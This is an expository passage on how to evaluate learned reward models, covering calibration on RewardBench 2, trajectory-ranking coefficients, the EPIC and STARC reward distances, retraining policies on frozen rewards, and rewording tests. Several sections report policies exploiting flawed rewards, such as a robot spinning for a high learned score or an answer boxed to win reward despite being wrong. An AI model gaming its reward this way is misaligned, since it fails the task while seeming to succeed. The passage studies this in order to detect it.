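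Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most questions have one right answer among four. They converted the four scores into the probability that each answer is the best. In the notation used here, that probability is

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

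which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two answers. (Their appendix writes the formula without the exponentials. Since ordinary reward scores can be negative, it presumably refers to scores that are already exponentiated.) They then pooled the predictions for all answers to all questions, sorted them into ten bins from 0–10% to 90–100%, and calculated the *expected calibration error*:

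$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share of right answers in bin } b - \text{average prediction in bin } b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in the bin and $n$ the total. Zero is the best possible result.

Calibration error can be a poor guide to accuracy. A reward model that gives all four answers the same score predicts a 25% chance that each is right. Since one answer in four is right, its calibration error is zero, even though it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A reward model that always scores the right answer 0.69 above each of the other three is right every time, but it predicts only 40% for the right answer and 20% for each wrong one. Its calibration error is ¼ × 0.6 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.30. Multiplying all its scores by ten would bring the error close to zero without changing any rankings.

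Thies and colleagues found that, among the Bradley-Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard, the better calibrated ones also tended to be more accurate, though some did better on one measure than on the other. The calibration ranking correlated most strongly with the rankings for staying on topic and for safety, and most weakly with those for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest this is because mathematical answers are either right or wrong, so a tiny slip ruins an otherwise good answer, while relevance and safety come in degrees.

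A simpler explanation may be the number of questions in each domain. The calibration error pools all the questions, and 54% of them come from the topic and safety domains, compared with 19% from mathematics and precise instructions. The larger domains would affect the calibration ranking more even if the tasks were all of the same kind.

Pooling can also hide errors that cancel out. Thies and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of days, when it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. Across all those days, the forecast looks perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a reward model could be overconfident about medical questions and underconfident about recipes and still have a low overall calibration error.

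These results are of limited use when stakeholders disagree. The benchmark labels each answer right or wrong, so the test checks whether a reward model's confidence tracks correctness, not whether a predicted 60% preference corresponds to 60% of people. Checking the latter would require several people's choices on each pair. Thies and colleagues also leave open how poor calibration affects a policy trained on the scores.

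### Ranking whole trajectories

In control tasks researchers can ask how well a reward function ranks complete trajectories, or even policies, and not only short clips. Muslimani and colleagues measure reward alignment in this way with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* had proposed earlier. A stakeholder compares pairs of trajectories. The reward function, together with its discount factor, ranks the same pairs by return. If an item is a policy whose results vary by chance, its expected return decides. The coefficient is then

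$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function order the same way, $Q$ the number they order in opposite ways, $X_0$ the number tied only under the reward function and $Y_0$ the number tied only in the person's ranking. Pairs that are tied in both drop out. The result runs from −1, for exactly opposite rankings, to 1 for identical ones. Statisticians know the formula as Kendall's tau-b.

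Ties lower the coefficient, but by less than ordering the same pairs at random would. Suppose a person ranks ten pairs without ties, and a crude reward function orders five of them correctly and gives equal returns on the other five. The coefficient is $5/\sqrt{10 \times 5} \approx 0.71$. If the reward function had ordered those other five pairs at random, it would have got about half of them wrong and scored about 0.5. The coefficient is undefined for a reward function that gives every trajectory the same return, because the denominator is zero.

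A useful property of the coefficient concerns *potential-based shaping*, a common way to speed up training. The designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi$, for instance a higher one closer to the goal, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at every step:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and the return changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, the negative of the starting state's potential. If two trajectories start in the same state, shaping shifts both returns by the same amount and does not change their order. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that run forever, the coefficient is guaranteed to stay the same under every such shaping exactly when the two sides of each comparison share the same distribution of starting states. This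 invariance is desirable because shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so a measure of alignment should not penalise it.

The condition about starting states matters in practice. Suppose two delivery vans each lose one point per step, without discounting. One starts five steps from its goal and drives straight there, for a return of −5. The other starts one step away but takes a detour and arrives after three steps, for a return of −3. The reward function ranks the detour higher. Shaping with a potential of minus the distance to the goal adds 5 points to the direct trip, bringing it to 0, and 1 point to the detour, bringing it to −2, which reverses the order. The shaped returns here equal the regret of each trip with the sign changed, so they rank the vans by how well they drove instead of how far.

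Shaping can also change the order of short clips. If a clip stops before the episode ends, its shaped return includes the potential of its last state, so two clips that start in the same state but end in different ones can swap order. The proof of invariance therefore does not cover the one- or two-second clips that labellers often compare.

When there are no ties, the coefficient contains the same information as accuracy. With $n$ pairs, $P + Q = n$, and the denominator is also $n$. Accuracy is $P/n$, so

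$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{n} = \frac{2P - n}{n} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a coefficient of 0, and an accuracy of 75% to 0.5. Like accuracy, the coefficient gives every pair equal weight regardless of the size of the difference in return, and it depends on which pairs the researcher chose.

### One error in six

The driving task from Muslimani and colleagues, described earlier, shows how agreement on most held-out comparisons can conceal a disagreement. Its reward function ranks a risky driver, who crashes one time in ten, above a parked car. Suppose a person would rather leave the car parked but otherwise agrees with the reward function.

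| Pair | Returns | Person prefers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip, risky driver | 10, 4 | Safe trip | Yes |
| Safe trip, parked car | 10, 0 | Safe trip | Yes |
| Safe trip, crash | 10, −50 | Safe trip | Yes |
| Risky driver, parked car | 4, 0 | Parked car | No |
| Risky driver, crash | 4, −50 | Risky driver | Yes |
| Parked car, crash | 0, −50 | Parked car | Yes |

The reward function gets five of the six comparisons right, so its accuracy is 83% and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. It correctly ranks a safe trip above a crash, but people already know that. Its one error is about whether to drive when safety is uncertain, which is the difficult decision.

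A reward function with a different fault can have the same coefficient. If the parked car had a return of 11 and everything else stayed the same, the only disagreement would be between the parked car and the safe trip, and the coefficient would again be 0.67. Training on that reward would produce a car that never moves, which would inconvenience its passengers but not injure them.

The coefficient also stays at 0.67 if the designer makes the original fault much worse. Changing the return for a crash from −50 to −1 raises the risky driver's expected return to 8.9 but leaves the order of the four items unchanged. Driving then has a higher expected return than parking until the chance of a crash reaches 91%, compared with 17% before. The reward function would rank the parked car above the risky driver only if the return for a crash were below −90.

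A researcher who compared only the safe trip, the parked car and the crash would find perfect agreement and a coefficient of 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including behaviours that differ in kind, which they obtained by partly training policies on various reward functions. In a simple grid world, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those computed from 1,200. Twelve trajectories give 66 pairs, few enough for a person to compare. But in a task where the important failures are rare, a sample of 12 could easily contain none of them.

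### How RewardBench 2 works

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to compare reward models for language models on the same questions. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, which lowers the risk that a reward model was trained on them. In five of the domains, a reward model scores four answers and succeeds only if it ranks the one right answer above all three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any given wrong answer 90% of the time will rank it above all three between 70% and 90% of the time. This is one reason its score here is usually lower than its accuracy on pairs.

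The domains differ in how Malik and colleagues decided what was right:

- *Factuality* (475 prompts) tests whether a reward model notices factual errors, some of them deliberate. Two language models checked the answers, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of cases where the two disagreed.
- *Precise instruction following* (160) adds a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". Software checks whether an answer complies, and all four answers come from the same language model so that their general quality is similar.
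- *Math* (183) relies on the most common answer from a pool of language models, and the researchers then verified every example by hand.
- *Safety* (450) mostly rewards declining harmful requests, according to written criteria and human checks.
- *Focus* (495) sets an answer to the actual prompt against answers to slightly altered versions of it.
- *Ties* (102) has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

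In the Ties domain, a reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored right answers. If the right answers are the colours of the rainbow, with scores from 2 to 3, and the best wrong answer scores 1.5, the order is correct, but the gap between right and wrong is only 0.5, while the right answers differ by up to 1. Training on such scores would push the policy more strongly towards one favourite colour than away from mistakes. This is the only part of the benchmark that considers the size of score differences.

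The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. The table shows some of the leading results from the 2025 paper. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

| Model | Precise instructions | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
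| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5, 72B) | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' best (Llama 3.1, 70B) | 41.9 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 76.1 |

LMUnit, Gemini and Claude served as model judges. Malik and colleagues asked such models both to rate each answer separately and to pick the best of the four, and reported whichever method worked better.

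The average hides large differences between domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead in mathematics but behind the others at recognising answers that had drifted off topic. Developers of a tutoring system and of a general assistant could sensibly choose different models from the same table. Small gaps between scores mean little, especially in the smaller domains. In a domain with 160 prompts, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points. The leading model's average has a standard error of roughly one point.

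The source of the answers can also bias the results. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from the language model they were built on, or from a related model, slightly higher than other reward models do. They drew the benchmark's answers from 20 models partly to limit this effect.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

Malik and colleagues labelled answers by correctness to avoid making subjective preferences a target. If the labels are right, disagreement among labellers no longer limits the accuracy a reward model can reach, and every miss is a real mistake by the model. But the approach only works for questions that have a right answer. To keep the safety domain uncontroversial, they removed categories of prompts, including subjective matters and requests that treat the system as a person. Some value judgements remain even so. In one example, the response labelled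 correct refuses to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun, but some stakeholders would surely prefer instructions with a warning about infection.

The alternative is to use people's own choices as labels. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark from 2024, has one set of questions labelled by correctness and another labelled by the votes of Chatbot Arena users. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models on it and on RewardBench 2. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.95 with scores on the correctness set and at 0.89 with scores on the human votes, which suggests that the choice of label hardly matters.

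Those figures depend heavily on three very poor reward models. Malik and colleagues had included these for contrast, having deliberately trained some models on reversed preferences. Without these three, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 with correctness and only 0.46 with human votes. The remaining 14 reward models scored within four points of one another on the human votes, so noise may account for part of the drop. Still, the high original correlation mainly shows that both tests give broken reward models low scores. It is weak evidence that, of two working reward models, the one with the higher RewardBench 2 score will also agree better with people.

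The highest-scoring model in the table comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tried to improve on both kinds of label. The team gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and trained eight reward models on the 26 million they judged reliable. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Language models labelled others, guided by similar examples that people had checked, and two reward models then filtered the rest.

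The filter kept some labels and reversed others. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of its reversals. Public preference data therefore contains many labels that careful reviewers reject. This makes accuracy on held-out pairs from the same sources less reliable, because a reward model scores higher when it reproduces a bad label than when it corrects one.

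The information and tools given to annotators also affected how much the reward model improved. Liu and colleagues started with a model that had an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, along with search engines and other tools for checking facts. This suggests that preferences people form after checking an answer carry more information about correctness than their first impressions. It does not show that the reward model came closer to what ordinary users want, because most of the benchmarks in the average have labels from automatic or synthetic sources.

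Because so few benchmark labels come directly from people, Liu and colleagues also compared their reward models with human judgements on an internal held-out set. The 8B model based on Llama 3.1 agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the set is internal, and the annotators may have followed the same rules that shaped the training data. How good 81.2% is also depends on how often people agree with one another on those pairs. If they agree 73% of the time, the reward model is close to the highest achievable accuracy. If they agree 90% of the time, that limit could be as high as 95%, and the reward model would still misjudge many pairs that people find clear.

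## Probing the reward function outside the data it was fitted to

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same policies, prompts and labellers as the training comparisons, so they show how a reward model scores familiar behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that optimising the reward always moves the policy away from such data, possibly towards behaviour that no labeller saw.

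Suppose a robot is feeding a patient, and $d$ is the signed distance of the spoon in front of the patient's mouth. The true reward is $-|d|$, which is highest when the spoon reaches the mouth. A second reward function is $-d$. As long as the spoon stays in front of the face, $d$ is positive and the two functions give identical scores, so held-out pairs of such trajectories cannot be used to distinguish them. Behind the patient's head, $d$ is negative, so the true reward falls as the spoon moves further away, while the second function keeps rising.

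In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this error in a simulated feeding robot. They used three tasks with a known true reward. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from that reward and fitted a reward model to them. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
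|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A weak training algorithm could also produce such failures, so Tien and colleagues checked how the learned reward scored the failed and successful policies. In the reaching task, the failed policy, which made the robot fold its arm and spin, scored 45.0, while the successful one scored 3.4. Training had therefore worked, and the learned reward was at fault.

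### Measuring the distance between reward functions

When researchers know the true reward, they can compare a learned reward with it without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance that ignores both changes, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Computing it takes three steps.

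The first step puts each reward function $R$ into a standard, or canonical, form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The expectation averages over random states $S$ and $S'$ and a random action $A$. Raising the potential of state $s$ lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving $s$ cancels the change. The other terms cancel the effect of the potential of the state where the step ends, and of any constant.

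The second step draws many transitions from a *coverage distribution*, such as the steps of a policy that acts at random, and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores scale. The third step converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and exactly opposite ones 1.

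For example, suppose a van is at either a depot or a shop, and at each step it stays or drives to the other place. It gets a reward of 4 for driving from the depot to the shop and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.5, and a designer adds shaping with a potential of 8 at the depot and 2 at the shop.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
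| Depot to depot | 0 | −4 | −4 | −1.5 |
| Depot to shop | 4 | −7 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shop to shop | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

For the delivery trip, the original reward averages 2 for leaving the depot, 0 for leaving the shop and 1 overall, so the canonical value is 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The shaped reward's averages are −3.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and its canonical value is −3 + 0.25 + 3.5 + 0.75, which is also 1.5. Shaping has changed all four rewards, but the EPIC distance is zero. Without the canonicalization step, the correlation between the original and shaped rewards would be −0.38 and the distance 0.83, as if they tended to conflict.

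A reward function that gives 4 for staying at the depot is 0.97 away from the original. One that gives 4 for the trip back to the depot is 0.45 away, even though shuttling back and forth is the best policy under both it and the original. That distance is still informative, because the best policies would differ if someone closed the road back. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example with two reward functions on a grid, which are 0.27 apart. Both have the same best route when every move succeeds, but one puts a heavy penalty next to that route, so the best routes differ when the ground is slippery. Comparing trained policies only on dry ground would reveal no difference.

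*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this kind of measure, which can be zero even when two reward functions assign different numbers, ideal for identifying equivalent rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that, on a related distance measure, almost all pairs of reward functions fall near the middle of the scale because they are roughly unrelated. A middling distance therefore does not mean that a learned reward is half right.

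A small EPIC distance also limits how much return a policy can lose by optimising the wrong function:

$$\text{return lost} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ is at least 1 and grows when the best policies make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $K$ is 1 and every reward is either 1 or −1, returns lie between −100 and 100. A distance of 0.01 then limits the loss to 16, but at a distance of 0.125 the limit is 200, which is the whole range. The guarantee is therefore useful only for nearly equivalent reward functions.

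### How well distances predict behaviour

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a moving point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They fitted reward functions to synthetic data generated from a known true reward, trained new policies on each function, and scored the policies by the true reward. They repeated the policy training in a second maze with the wall moved. The table shows each function's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, followed by the policies' returns. Returns closer to zero are better.

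| Reward function | Random steps | Expert's steps | Mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, those with a smaller distance from the true reward produced better policies in both mazes. The last row shows the main weakness of the measure, which is that it can miss errors in states the distribution rarely covers. Gleave and colleagues built Mirage to match the true reward everywhere except near one distant state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random steps rarely reach that state and the expert's never come close, so under either distribution Mirage has a smaller distance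 than the reward learned from comparisons. Only the mixture reveals the error, because its steps get round the wall and then stray.

The choice of coverage distribution can also reverse the ranking of reward models that were not designed to deceive. Tien and colleagues fitted some reward models to noisy comparisons and others to clean ones. The noisy models were closer to the true reward when the coverage came from the data used for fitting, but the clean models were closer when it came from the behaviour of policies during reinforcement learning. The second distribution is the one that matters, but researchers who want to avoid training a policy do not have it.

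EPIC's canonical form pairs random states, so it needs scores for steps that cannot happen, such as a jump across the maze. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), learned rewards are inaccurate on such steps, which lie outside their training data. The paper proposes DARD, which builds the canonical form from the environment's actual transitions instead.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, repairs two further defects. One concerns chance. If a coin toss follows an action, a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails has the same expected value as 5 for either result, so every policy does equally well under both. EPIC can still report a positive distance between them, whereas STARC treats them as equivalent. The other concerns the regret bound. EPIC's bound depends on the size of individual rewards, which may be large even when all policies earn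 nearly the same return. STARC instead measures the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's expected returns under the two rewards, and the second reward ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some pair of policies really would be costly to confuse. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

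Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. However, a STARC distance applies to only one set of transition rules. If the coin in the example became biased, the two rewards would no longer be equivalent, and only EPIC's distance would have indicated beforehand that they could differ. Skalse and colleagues answer that researchers can use the rules of whichever environment they care about, which is reasonable if they know what that environment will be.

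In larger tasks, estimates of the distance between two rewards are also less reliable than the theory. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct distance was 0. They think this happened because sampling noise always adds to the estimate. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.71 for the negated true reward, so they still ranked the three rewards correctly despite the wrong values.

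All these distances require a reference to compare the model against. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs only a person's ranking, but EPIC and STARC need a numerical reward for every transition, which a person who wants a polite assistant or a careful driver cannot supply. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in reward to a large human dataset. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a model 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward, but nobody can verify the 0.05 without the true reward. They also suggest comparing models fitted by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This helps against accidents of training but not against a mistake in the labels, since every model in the group may have learned it.

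Computation is a smaller obstacle. In a simple task, Gleave and colleagues obtained a rough set of EPIC distances in 17 seconds.

### Training a new policy on the finished reward

In many control experiments, researchers train the policy and the reward model together and report how well the final policy does. This can hide a bad reward model, because the policy may have learned useful habits from earlier versions and may never visit the places where the final version is wrong. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) therefore froze the finished reward model, trained a new policy on it from a random start, and scored both the new and original policies by the true reward. The preference comparisons were again synthetic.

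One of their environments was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparison, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they fitted ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse. A researcher who judged the settings only by the original policies would have chosen the one whose reward models were worst for training new policies.

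McKinney and colleagues suspect that the better-trained policies produced too narrow a dataset. Most clips showed fast running, and few showed the stages between flailing and running. A new policy starts by flailing, and the reward model has had little data on that behavior. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and longer training had no significant effect of this kind in their simpler grid environment.

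That grid had two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the policy earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons included little data from the outer room, and the reward models sometimes gave its squares high scores by accident. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Accidental errors differ between models, and averaging five independent errors cuts their typical size by a factor of √5, about 2.2. The original policies did equally well with one model or five, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the benefit.

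The maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues show a similar failure. Two policies trained alongside rewards as they were learned from demonstrations had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

A developer who needs only one policy for one fixed environment can keep the original policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method has learned a policy and not a reward. This matters when someone wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different robot. It is less clear how far their results apply to language models, where training starts from a model that already writes sensible answers. A reward model that cannot train a policy from scratch may be adequate there, though it could still mistakenly give bad answers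 high scores.

Retraining requires a full reinforcement learning run for every new policy, and several runs are necessary because results vary by chance. A true reward or human judges must then score the outcome. A poor result may come from a failed run rather than a flawed reward, so it helps to also use the check by Tien and colleagues, which compares the learned reward's scores for a good and a bad policy.

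### Results that do not carry over to another task

A good result from retraining still describes only the environment in which it took place. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, argue that this is a general problem in human-robot interaction research, where most measures belong to one of two classes. *Parameter-based* measures compare the learned weights with the user's true weights. *Reward-based* measures let the robot plan with the learned weights and calculate how much true reward the resulting trajectory earns. (They treat accuracy on held-out choices as a separate class, which they call indirect and dependent on the choice of test questions.)

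The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a trip's length and its jerkiness. The usual parameter-based measure, *alignment*, is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, so 1 is perfect. In one example, the user gives both features a weight of 0.5. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4, and both have an alignment of 0.98. On one route, the user's ideal trajectory earns −5.84, A's earns −5.92 and B's earns −6.36, so A is better. On a second route, B's trajectory earns the same as the ideal, −3.39, and A's earns −3.56. Alignment doesn't distinguish the two estimates, and choosing the one with the higher reward on the first route would mean choosing the worse one for the second.

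Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that whenever alignment is below 1, the loss in true reward can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the user weights two features at 0.5 each and the estimated weights are 0.51 and 0.49, which gives an alignment of 0.9998. The robot chooses between a trip that scores 0 on both features and one that scores 100 and −102. The second trip is worth 50 − 51 = −1 to the user, but the estimated weights give it 51 − 49.98 = 1.02, so the robot takes it. Multiplying the features by a thousand raises the user's loss to 1,000 and leaves the alignment unchanged. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that near-perfect reward in a training task guarantees nothing about reward in a test task.

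These proofs cover any task, including ones with features of unlimited size. A real trip across town can only be so long or so jerky, so the experiments are a better guide to practice. Wilde and Alonso-Mora used a navigation task, a driving simulator and a robot arm that serves drinks. They drew 100 random sets of weights, picked some at random to serve as users, and treated all 100 as possible estimates. Repeating this with 40 random seeds gave 1,000 user-task pairs.

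| Average correlation | Navigation | Driving | Serving drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with true reward earned | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Reward in one task with reward in another | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of measure were informative on average, but individual cases varied widely. In the driving simulator, the correlation between alignment and reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 depending on the user and the task. Estimates transferred well between tasks for the drinks robot. In driving, the rank correlation between tasks was 0.76, so estimates that did well in one task usually did well in the next, though the amounts differed.

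The estimates were random guesses rather than the output of a learning algorithm. Most were probably further from the user's weights than a competent algorithm would get, so the correlations do not show how often a published evaluation is misleading. The parameter-based half of the critique also barely applies to neural reward models, whose millions of parameters have no agreed meaning. The other half applies to any reward model that developers test on one set of prompts or roads and use on another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend using several test tasks, perhaps deliberately difficult ones. The result from the two mazes suggests that a reward distance with broad coverage can also help.

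### Irrelevant features and noisy labels

Researchers can also change one part of the input at a time to see what a reward model depends on. The reaching robot's true reward used only the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs, the policy improved greatly, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose only slightly.

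A small error can have this effect because training can magnify it. In the reaching data, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, so the reward model put a small positive weight on speed. Suppose the weight is 0.05 and speeds in the data stay below 2. Speed then adds less than 0.1 to a score and rarely changes which trajectory wins a comparison. But if a robot spins at a speed of 100, speed adds 5 to its score.

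Missing inputs also caused failures. When the feeding robot's reward model could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the policy had enough information to do the task. The failure arose because the reward model lacked information it needed to explain the preferences.

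Tien and colleagues also tested four kinds of label noise, including flipping one label in ten. Policies became much worse while the reward models' accuracy stayed high, and with two kinds of noise accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Adding a penalty for leaving the training data did not help, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

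The researchers knew which inputs were irrelevant because they had the true reward. With real labellers they would have to guess, and they would not test for a confusion that nobody suspected. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a related problem that this kind of test would also miss. If the coin in a video game is always on the right during training, a policy may learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. The reward can be entirely correct, and the fault appears only when someone moves the coin.

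### Rewording questions and answers

For language models, the simplest controlled change alters the text but not which answer is better. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and tested ten of its leading reward models. Some changes were artificial, such as wrapping every text in quotation marks, while others imitated ordinary use, such as typing errors, paraphrases and speech recognition. In most cases both answers received the same treatment, so even a reward model that penalizes typing errors should rank them in the same order as before.

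Reward models of every type and size lost accuracy, and under the harsher changes accuracy often fell below 50%. Among seven models of the most common type, the one that did best on the original questions lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. A benchmark's ranking of models may therefore depend on how its questions happen to be worded.

In the mathematics questions, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case, so some of the earlier success had come from recognising the box. A policy trained on that reward could earn reward by boxing wrong answers, and the original benchmark would not have revealed it.

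Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For each answer $y$ with a target score $t$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, they minimised

$$\big(r(x,y) - t\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The table gives accuracy on the original questions and then on the altered ones.

| Category | Standard training | Training with paraphrases |
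|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The second model was less accurate on the original questions in every category but more accurate on the altered ones in every category except safety. A model judge also consistently preferred the second model's answers, with win rates of up to 59%, both when each model picked the best of 64 answers and when such picks were used for further training. A developer who compared the two by accuracy on the original benchmark would have chosen the worse one.

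That evidence comes from one pair of reward models, and no humans judged the answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the judge and had also written the paraphrases used in training, which may have biased the result towards answers in its own style. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the automatic paraphrases by hand, so others may have changed the original meaning.

Rewording tests need no new labels and no policy training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reproduced the 28 changes to test new reward models built on three different language models. But the tests detect only the weaknesses that someone thought to include. One example is a bias toward length, since labellers often prefer longer answers. One of the 28 changes appends empty phrases such as "and true is true", but to measure how much a reward model favours length, researchers would have to pad only the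 worse answer and record how often it then scores above the better one.

### Biases inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by fitting a trained language model to comparisons, so it starts with whatever the language model absorbed from its training text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tests how much of this remains after fitting. The researchers give the reward model a question and have it score every item in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They then use word lists from psychology to find which values the highest- and lowest-scoring words express.

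Researchers found systematic differences in values between published reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, and those built on Google's Gemma. Because published models also differ in their training data, the researchers trained their own on both bases, controlling the source and amount of data, and found that the differences persisted.

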